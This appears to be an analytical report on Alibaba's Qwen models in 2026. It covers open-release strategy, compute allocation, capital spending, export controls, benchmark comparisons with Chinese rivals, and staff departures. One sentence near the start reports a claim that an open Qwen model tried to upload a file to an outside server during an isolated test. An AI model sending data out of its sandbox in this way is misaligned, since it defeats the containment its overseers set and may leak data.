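Safety may also have played a part. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to make the model better at attacking computer systems, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A month earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. But these reports don't show that Alibaba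 closed Qwen4-Max for safety reasons, and the open Qwen4 model followed within three weeks.

### How a free model can cost Alibaba a customer

A retailer that wants Qwen to answer customers' emails can pay Alibaba for each token, run a free model itself, or pay another cloud company to run that model. Alibaba has paid for the training in all three cases, but it sells tokens only in the first. It can still earn money from the second if the retailer rents machines from Alibaba Cloud.

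Alibaba used to rely on that last possibility. Caixin's digest describes a strategy of providing computing infrastructure and open models, and expecting profits to follow as people used more tokens. That suited a company that mostly rented out chips, and the Financial Times found that Alibaba still did in April. But in March, Wu had told investors that model-as-a-service would become a key driver of the cloud business. Free models are a bigger problem for that plan, because a customer who rents a chip and runs Qwen on it isn't buying Alibaba's tokens.

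The amount of paid use a free model displaces depends partly on its size. A model that runs on a phone may do work that nobody would have paid an online service for. Most customers can't run a model with trillions of parameters on their own machines, but rival cloud companies can host it. DeepLearning.AI expected these companies to compete on price once Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. The $50 million limit in the licence gives Alibaba some protection from the biggest of them.

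Keeping a model closed also has a downside for Alibaba if developers can get something similar elsewhere. A developer who can't download the best Qwen model may download Kimi instead and build tools and products around it. Alibaba would lose that developer's bug reports and perhaps a future cloud customer, without selling any more tokens.

In April, Thorbecke expected Chinese companies to mix open and closed releases. She argued that free models bring prestige but don't pay for training, and that companies can escape China's AI price war by charging for their most advanced models. Alibaba has roughly done this, releasing smaller models openly and usually keeping its best ones closed. Qwen3.8-Max suggests that Alibaba will make exceptions when a competitor's open model threatens its position.

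### What do three billion downloads count?

Alibaba often cites downloads to show that its open strategy is succeeding. The published figures cover different periods:

| Date | Downloads | Open Qwen models | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million in total | Over 200 | Over 100,000 |
| February–March 2026 | Over 1 billion in total | Over 400 | – |
| August 2026 | Over 3 billion in six months | Over 460 | Over 300,000 |

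A derivative is a model made by changing an existing one, for example by training it further on legal documents. Zhou Jingren told LatePost in 2025 that the count included only derivatives that developers had reported, so the real number was higher.

The August figures come from a company statement reported by Bloomberg in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Rai writes that the models gained three billion downloads "in the past six months". With the billion that Alibaba had already counted, the total would be about four billion. If Alibaba meant three billion since 2023, the six-month figure would be closer to two billion. Either six-month figure would be far more than the 250 million downloads that Qwen gained in the seven months to April 2025.

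Rai compares Alibaba's three billion downloads with Hugging Face figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The comparison may exaggerate Alibaba's lead, because Alibaba counts its releases on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, its own model-sharing site. But Hugging Face independently called Qwen "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem".

Downloads aren't the same as users, because one company's servers may fetch the same model hundreds of times. They are also very weak evidence of whether Alibaba's strongest models stayed open. The six months ended in mid-August, when the open version of Qwen3.8-Max was only days old, so most of the downloads must have been of Qwen 3.5, the two modest Qwen 3.6 models and older releases, many of which came from Lin's time. At one point, Qwen's page for the open flagship showed just 978 downloads in a month, possibly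 because the model had just been released.

Downloads of Alibaba's models were growing fast in early summer, even though the newest Qwen generation had no open models. Alibaba could keep every new flagship closed and still report rising downloads for years, as long as people kept using its older and smaller models.

### Who set the open-source policy?

Zhou already ran the laboratory when Lin resigned, and LatePost and Caixin's insiders both said he decided the policy on open models. The Financial Times could still give the impression that a businessman had replaced Lin, because it described Lin as a leading proponent of open models and Zhou as "a business veteran" whom Alibaba had brought in to lead its AI division.

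Zhou had defended that policy in a 2025 interview with LatePost, which Pandaily translated. He said models would become a basic input for other businesses, so making them free would help the whole industry grow. Open release would also let talented people around the world improve the technology and let companies experiment with it for free.

Zhou traced the policy to 2022, when Alibaba launched ModelScope and opened nearly 400 models from DAMO Academy. Alibaba decided to open Qwen in August 2023. When LatePost asked whether senior managers had worried about losing sales, Zhou said there had been no heated discussions. He was speaking for the company ahead of a major release, so he may have made the history sound tidier than it was. Even so, it would be odd for him to claim the reasoning as his own in such detail if it had mainly been Lin's.

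Lin was still important in carrying out the policy, because someone in his job could influence which model sizes the team trained, how soon it published them and how well the models worked with other people's software. The small models may be missing because he left, but a chip shortage or a change in customer demand could also explain it.

The releases suggest that no one person's beliefs determined how open Qwen was. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin led the team. Zhou was in charge of the models in April, when Alibaba moved towards closed releases. Wu had taken over by August, when Alibaba opened its largest model so far, even though his plans depended on selling tokens. He was still in charge in November, when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

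## Did Qwen's researchers get more compute?

Alibaba spent much more on AI infrastructure after Eddie Wu promised to mobilise "group resources" for its models. It has not published how much of the new capacity Qwen's researchers could use, so outsiders cannot check whether Wu kept his promise. Indirect evidence suggests that Qwen could run bigger training jobs by the summer, although Alibaba's cloud sales to outside customers were soon growing faster than those to its own divisions.

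### Why researchers at a cloud company run short

Alibaba Cloud can't rent out the chips that Qwen trains on. Suppose Qwen wants 10,000 chips for 30 days, and customers would pay $2 an hour for each. Thirty days is 720 hours, so Alibaba would give up $14.4 million in rent (10,000 × 720 × $2).

The cost depends on demand for those chips. If customers would have rented only half of them, Alibaba would lose $7.2 million. If all of them would have been idle, the run would cost little more than the electricity. Demand was already strong before Lin resigned. In November 2025, Sun (2025) reported that Wu said customer demand for AI services was growing faster than Alibaba could install servers. The investment research firm Morningstar thought Alibaba was reluctant to forecast faster cloud growth partly because components were scarce and partly because Alibaba's own use of AI cloud services varied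 from quarter to quarter.

Alibaba's financial targets also favour customers over research. Wu wants the cloud business to earn more than $100 billion from outside customers in 2030, with a 20% margin, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Chips that Qwen uses for research add nothing to that total until somebody pays to use the resulting model. Management also told investors in August that most of the short-term value in AI lay in chips and cloud infrastructure, according to a summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A manager who took these statements seriously would hesitate to turn a customer away, though neither is a rule for dividing up chips.

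### A smaller team than ByteDance's

Qwen's core team had just over 100 people, but estimates for ByteDance's Seed division vary widely. KrASIA's adaptation of 36Kr's report gives close to 2,000, while 36Kr's own English text gives nearly 1,000, which is probably a translation error. TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* also gives 2,000, citing news reports. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) gives 1,500.

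The digest also puts Tongyi Lab as a whole at 600 people. Seed works on more than language models, so it is fairer to compare it with the whole lab. By these figures, Seed was about three times as large, rather than 15 or 20 times.

Headcount doesn't show how many chips a team has, and a small team could easily have more per researcher than a large one. But several Qwen insiders had told 36Kr that limited compute and infrastructure support had long slowed their work on new models, according to KrASIA. Alibaba's and ByteDance's budgets were much closer in size than their research staffs. ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 was nearly 150 billion yuan and Alibaba's was 124 billion, according to Caixin's digest. If Qwen had far less compute than Seed, how Alibaba allocated its chips was probably part of the reason.

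### Half-used chips over the Lunar New Year

Caixin's article says that Alibaba Token Hub, the business group Wu formed on 16 March, "centralizes fragmented computing resources". The digest adds that Alibaba used only 50% of its computing resources over the Lunar New Year because separate units held their own. That percentage is a rough indication at best, because it comes from a machine-written summary that doesn't specify which units or chips it covers, or whether it was an average.

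Another part of the company was short of capacity that season. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that a surge of users caused outages in the Qwen app on 6 February, as Alibaba began its holiday giveaways, and that the company said it was "urgently adding resources". Software faults can also cause outages, but the company's response suggests that it needed more machines.

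Pooling can make more chips available without Alibaba having to buy any. Suppose five units each have 2,000 chips and use half of them. Alibaba has 5,000 idle chips, but each unit has only 1,000 to spare, so none can start a training run that needs 4,000. If the units share their chips, the run can start at once, with 1,000 left over for a sudden rise in demand.

The gain would be smaller. A large training run needs compatible chips with very fast connections between them, usually in one place, and the spare chips from five units may be of different types and in different cities. Apps also need spare capacity for busy hours. Researchers can borrow it overnight only if they can save their progress and return the chips in the morning. Alibaba says it has software for managing clusters of mixed chips, including its own designs, which would help with the differences in chip type.

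TMTPost wrote that Token Hub was meant to end Alibaba's internal fragmentation. But the new group didn't include the cloud division, which rents out the chips. Alibaba does not appear to have published a utilisation rate since then. Even if pooling worked, the freed chips could have gone to the Qwen app or to paying users of the models rather than to researchers.

### What Alibaba spent after March

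The table gives Alibaba's figures in billions of yuan, taken from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), 饶's report on the September quarter and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The two revenue figures for September 2025 are calculated from growth rates.

| Measure | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2025 | September quarter 2026 |
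|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group capital spending | 38.7 | 67.7 | 31.5 | 50.5 |
| Cloud and chip division: revenue | 33.4 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 61.0 |
| AI labs and apps: revenue | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and apps: adjusted operating loss | 3.2 | 13.9 | 3.4 | 10.5 |

Alibaba's capital spending from April to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan, 68% more than in the same six months of 2025. That is nearly as much as the roughly 120 billion yuan Alibaba (2025) reported spending on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025.

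Wu's March letter can't have caused much of the increase. Alibaba had announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and by that November Wu had suggested it might spend more. Companies also order servers well ahead of delivery, so before Lin resigned, Alibaba had probably already committed some of the money it spent in the June quarter.

Alibaba's computing capacity probably grew by less than its spending. The company attributed part of the spending increase to higher prices for chip components and part to buying more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that AI agents need for running programs and handling files. CPUs do little of the heavy arithmetic in model training. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (定焦One, 2026) reports that Tencent spent 65.1 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than Alibaba, but cautions that delivery dates make single-quarter figures unreliable.

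### Export rules and Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba can't buy as many chips as it can afford. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese AI companies had been using such centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them.

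Wu told investors the same day that new export controls on compute would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027, and that policy changes around the world might lead it to lower its long-term capacity target and investment plan, according to 饶. The target was 20 gigawatts of data centres. He also forecast cloud revenue growth of 30–45% for the following year; 定焦One says the earlier guidance was 50%. How badly the export controls hurt Qwen depends on how much of its training runs abroad. Even if all of it runs in China, the researchers will face more competition for chips there as customers lose access to chips abroad.

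Alibaba's alternative is its own chip designer, T-Head. Wu told investors that Qwen was already training its next generation of models on T-Head chips, as Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reported. Chinese companies had usually trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run the finished models. Training on T-Head chips could give Qwen a supply that needs no American licence. None of the reports of the call gives the number of T-Head chips or specifies whether they are used for all of the training.

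A much larger supply is due in 2027. Alibaba expects to start mass production of a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter and to offer large V900 clusters commercially in the second. In 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, Wu says the V900 has three times the computing performance of the current M890. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," he said, according to Yicai's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

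Qwen will have to compete for these chips too. By August, more than 650 outside customers were using T-Head's Zhenwu chips through Alibaba Cloud, and Wu expects worldwide demand for compute to exceed supply for several years. Global Times reported that he also said the extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable". That implies a chip shortage was still holding back model development in November, more than eight months after Zhou Jingren told the researchers that a broader plan was coming.

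### How much reached Qwen?

In August, Alibaba began reporting its AI laboratories in a division separate from most of its other businesses, but that division also includes the Qwen app and QwenWork, a workplace agent. The division's revenue plus its loss roughly equals its costs, which were about 17 billion yuan in the June quarter and 15 billion in the September quarter, up from about 6 billion in each of the same quarters a year earlier.

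Alibaba attributed the larger losses to more investment in AI capabilities and the higher cost of running the Qwen app, but didn't say how much each contributed. The investment could include chips for Qwen's researchers, but the cost of running the app could grow by billions without the researchers getting any. Company-wide spending on product development also rose by half in the June quarter, to 22.5 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to technology infrastructure and research staff.

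The cloud division's accounts are another clue, because the division sells to the rest of Alibaba as well as to outside customers. In the June quarter, its total revenue and its outside revenue both grew 45%, so its internal sales must have grown at about the same rate. In the September quarter, total revenue grew 53% and outside revenue grew 64%, so internal sales grew more slowly than outside sales.

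Figures in the transcript put an upper limit on that slower growth. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 49% of the cloud division's recurring revenue from outside customers, so those customers paid at least 36.6 billion of the division's 61 billion yuan in revenue. If that outside revenue grew 64%, internal sales grew by at most about 40%.

This is revenue, not a count of chips, and it includes storage and software. The internal buyers also include Taobao and the Qwen app, and Alibaba may charge its divisions different prices. Qwen's researchers could have received a larger share of the internal total even though that total grew slowly. But there is no sign in the accounts that Alibaba was moving capacity from customers to its own staff, which would have been the clearest response to the researchers' complaint in March.

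The models are the best evidence that Qwen got more compute. By a common rule of thumb, the computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters (those it uses for each token) multiplied by the number of training tokens. The largest open Qwen 3.5 model has 17 billion active parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, launched in August, has 95 billion. With the same amount of data, the newer model would need 5.6 times as much computation. The increase over Lin's trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen3-Max, was probably smaller.

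Researchers may still not have enough chips for other work, even though the flagship is bigger. Most lab experiments are small tests of an idea, and one very large training run can leave fewer chips for them. The narrower range of open models after March would make sense if management had concentrated its chips on the flagship. The researchers who questioned Zhou in March are best placed to judge, but none of them seems to have publicly described the supply of chips since.

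## Did the departures set Qwen back?

Independent tests show no delay of six months to a year at Qwen after the departures. Its best models trailed at least one Chinese rival's in January and February, and they still did in August and November, usually by fewer points. An investor quoted by 36Kr on 4 March had expected a delay of that length if the group around Lin left.

The investor's condition was only partly met. Only a small part of the team is known to have left, and Liu Dayiheng, the later head of Qwen, stayed. The longer end of the forecast also runs until March 2027. But a six-month delay would probably have left a visible gap in Qwen's releases by now, and Alibaba launched new generations in April, around June, in August and in November, never more than about three and a half months apart.

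Frequent releases are weak evidence of progress, because a company decides what deserves a new version number. Nusca contrasts the two months between Qwen 3.7 and Qwen 3.8 with the year between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 in between, so its real pace was closer to Qwen's.

### Scores against Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. The firm replaces tests as models improve, so scores in different rows of the table may not be comparable. A dash marks a gap in the published comparisons.

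| Date (2026) | Qwen | Moonshot | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking: 40 | Kimi K2.5: 47 | GLM-4.7: 42 | V3.2: 42 |
| 17 February | Qwen3.5-397B: 45 | Kimi K2.5: 47 | GLM-5: 50 | – |
| Early August | Qwen3.8-Max: 56 | Kimi K3: 57 | GLM-5.2: 51 | – |
| Mid-August | Qwen3.8-Max: 58 | – | GLM-5.3: 60 | V4 Pro: 53 |
| Late October to mid-November | Qwen4-Max: 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | GLM-5.3: 32 | V4.1 Flash: 32 |

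The first two rows show that Qwen was already behind while Lin led it. Its closed flagship scored below all three rivals in January (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2026), and the open model that followed in February ranked third among open-weight models (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026).

Moonshot stayed ahead of Qwen throughout, but Qwen's lag was short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 points. Qwen3.8-Max followed 17 days later and scored one point less, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Qwen would have struggled to get that close if the departures had set it back half a year.

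Qwen and Zhipu changed places several times. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, scored 60, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 32 and a September update of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. The update may have helped Qwen, but the new tests probably mattered too, since 60% of the index now depends on private questions or answers that developers can't train on.

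Alibaba kept its best models closed in spring 2026, so rankings of open models couldn't show how good they were. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed the three leading open models as Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, with 54 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 52. None was Alibaba's. The company's next closed flagship ranked fifth among all models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model*.

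On the other date, the end of October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max cut the gap to three points in mid-November. A comparison on any single day therefore partly reflects which company released a model most recently.

Qwen was much further behind the best American models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October index with 58 points, 15 more than Qwen4-Max scored three weeks later. Other Chinese companies also trailed the American models, so Lin's departure is unlikely to explain the gap. On the new index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12.

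The research group Epoch AI runs a separate index that combines a different set of tests. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives Alibaba's February model 147 points, the same as Zhipu's model of that month. Alibaba's model ranked 13th of 158 models when it came out and has since dropped to 83rd of 242, so the rankings would have shown it if Qwen had stopped improving for six months.

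### When would Lin's absence start to show?

Qwen 3.5-Omni and Qwen 3.6-Plus are a poor test of whether the departures set Qwen back. Alibaba released both within a month of Lin's resignation, so his team must have done most of the work while he was there. Qwen 3.7 is harder to attribute to either his team or his successors. Qwen 3.8 and Qwen4 are probably the first generations that his successors mostly shaped, though even these may rely on data, software and designs from his time.

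Qwen's top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose 22 points in less than six months. Artificial Analysis has rescored the February model at 34, apparently on the version of the index it used in the summer. On that version, Qwen3.7-Max scored 46 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 56. Part of the gain came from Qwen3.8-Max's much larger size, and a company can get that kind of improvement by using more chips.

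Two later results are harder to explain by chips alone. Qwen4-Max is no larger than Qwen3.8-Max, yet it scored nine points higher and cost about 67% less to test, according to 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the small open model Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing" and noted that it scored only one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Achieving that score with 27 billion parameters takes skilled researchers, so the team evidently kept much of its expertise.

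Nobody can know how Qwen would have done if Lin had stayed. It might have overtaken Moonshot, or it might have done worse if his exit was what made Eddie Wu pay attention to the researchers' shortage of chips. The scores reflect both the departures and management's response, and the two effects can't be separated. A setback of a month or two could easily go unnoticed.

### Did Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3?

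When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, it said the model edged out Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, as Nusca reported. This was a company's claim about tests it had selected. Outside results were mixed:

| Measure | Date (2026) | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Early August | 56 | 57 |
| Agentic Index | 6 August | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| GDPval-AA (work tasks) | Early August | 1,739 | 1,685 |
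| Arena, overall | 3–9 August | 1,497 (6th) | 1,485 (14th) |
| Cost per Intelligence Index task | Early August | $1.14 | $0.86 |

Qwen did best at agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单* reported that it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, ahead of the American models that had usually led it. It did so partly by taking more steps. The Decoder found that on GDPval-AA, the new model took 64 steps per task, up from its predecessor's 14, which made it slower and more expensive.

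On Arena, people choose between two anonymous answers, so the scores measure preference rather than correctness. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), scores within the margin of error count as ties, and the top ten models were less than 20 points apart. Qwen's eight-place lead over Kimi K3 therefore looks larger than it was.

Qwen3.8-Max also got worse at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. It guessed in 40% of those cases, up from 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. The rate had been far higher under Lin, at 88% for the open Qwen 3.5 model in February.

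Alibaba's claim was fair for agentic tasks, but Kimi K3 was slightly better overall and cheaper to use. By September, an updated Qwen3.8-Max had a clearer win in web development, where it ranked first on Code Arena with 1,691 points, according to *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max，前端编程能力领先Kimi K3* (杨, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that the company made a similar claim in November, saying Qwen4-Max had outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. Code Arena's web-development ranking, where Qwen4-Max was sixth with 1,750 points, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, supports the claim about Claude. The claim about Kimi is less certain, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and computer use, in Artificial Analysis's October results.

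Qwen gained 59 points on Code Arena between September and November and still fell from first place to sixth. Other companies were improving just as fast.

### Usage and sales

Qwen was outside OpenRouter's top five in late February, but in April Qwen 3.6-Plus reached the top with a record 1.4 trillion tokens in a day, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's article. Lin had left only weeks earlier and the model was built largely under him, so the recovery is better evidence for his team's work than for the new leadership's. A one-day record also doesn't show how many developers kept using the model.

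Caixin put Alibaba Cloud's revenue growth at 36% in the last quarter of 2025, and growth reached 53% in the September quarter of 2026. DIGITIMES Asia reported that AI products made up 30% of revenue from outside customers in the March quarter. In the September quarter, they made up 49% of recurring revenue from outside customers. The bases of the two percentages differ slightly, but not enough to explain the increase.

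These results make it unlikely that customers left in large numbers because of the resignations. They are much weaker evidence about Qwen itself, because AI revenue includes revenue from renting out chips, which customers may use to run another company's model. Revenue from model-as-a-service alone would be a better measure, but no outlet seems to have reported comparable figures from before and after March. The deadline for Alibaba's target of a thirtyfold rise in token revenue is still a few weeks away.

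The market-share figures cover the first half of 2025, so they can't show whether Alibaba gained or lost market share after Lin resigned. The research firm Omdia ranked Alibaba first in China's AI cloud market, with 35.8%, according to Caixin's digest. IDC put it well behind ByteDance for the same period, so the two firms must have defined the market differently.

### Who left and who joined after March

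No other senior member of the Qwen model team seems to have left publicly after the March departures. Alibaba denied the two most prominent reports of further exits, which were about Zhou Jingren and Zhou Hao. Junior researchers may well have left without attracting attention.

Alibaba's competitors were trying to hire people to work on foundation models. According to Caixin's digest, Tencent was advertising more of these jobs in the spring than either Alibaba or ByteDance, and it frequently doubled salaries. Anyone who stayed at Qwen probably had other offers.

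The record on hiring is thinner. Alibaba's best-known recruits of the period arrived before Wu promised in his March letter to try harder, so they can't be counted as a result of it. Zhou Hao joined in January, and DIGITIMES Asia dates Zhang Di's return from Kuaishou to November 2025. Caixin's digest, written six weeks after the letter, describes Alibaba as behind Tencent and ByteDance in recruiting for foundation models. Alibaba may have caught up since then, but no senior outside hire for Qwen appears to have been announced.

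### What Lin did next

Lin is the "Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer" in China Daily's August headline about a company being started in Shanghai. Company records list him as the legal representative of Pragmatik Labs' main Chinese entity. The newspaper doesn't name the entity's ten shareholders, so it is unclear whether they include other people from Qwen.

His first round of funding raised several hundred million dollars at a valuation of $2 billion, according to TechNode. One investor was the government-backed Shanghai Future Industry Fund (Dina, 2026, *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*). In November the company raised tens of millions more from investors including the carmaker Geely and the investment firms CDH Investments and HyT Capital. By then it was valued at $5 billion, up from $2 billion in August.

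The valuation reflects what investors expect of Lin and doesn't measure what Alibaba lost. But it gives him the means to hire experienced researchers, and his former colleagues at Qwen would be obvious candidates. If he recruits several of them, some of the harm to Alibaba from his departure will come long after the period the investor's forecast covered.
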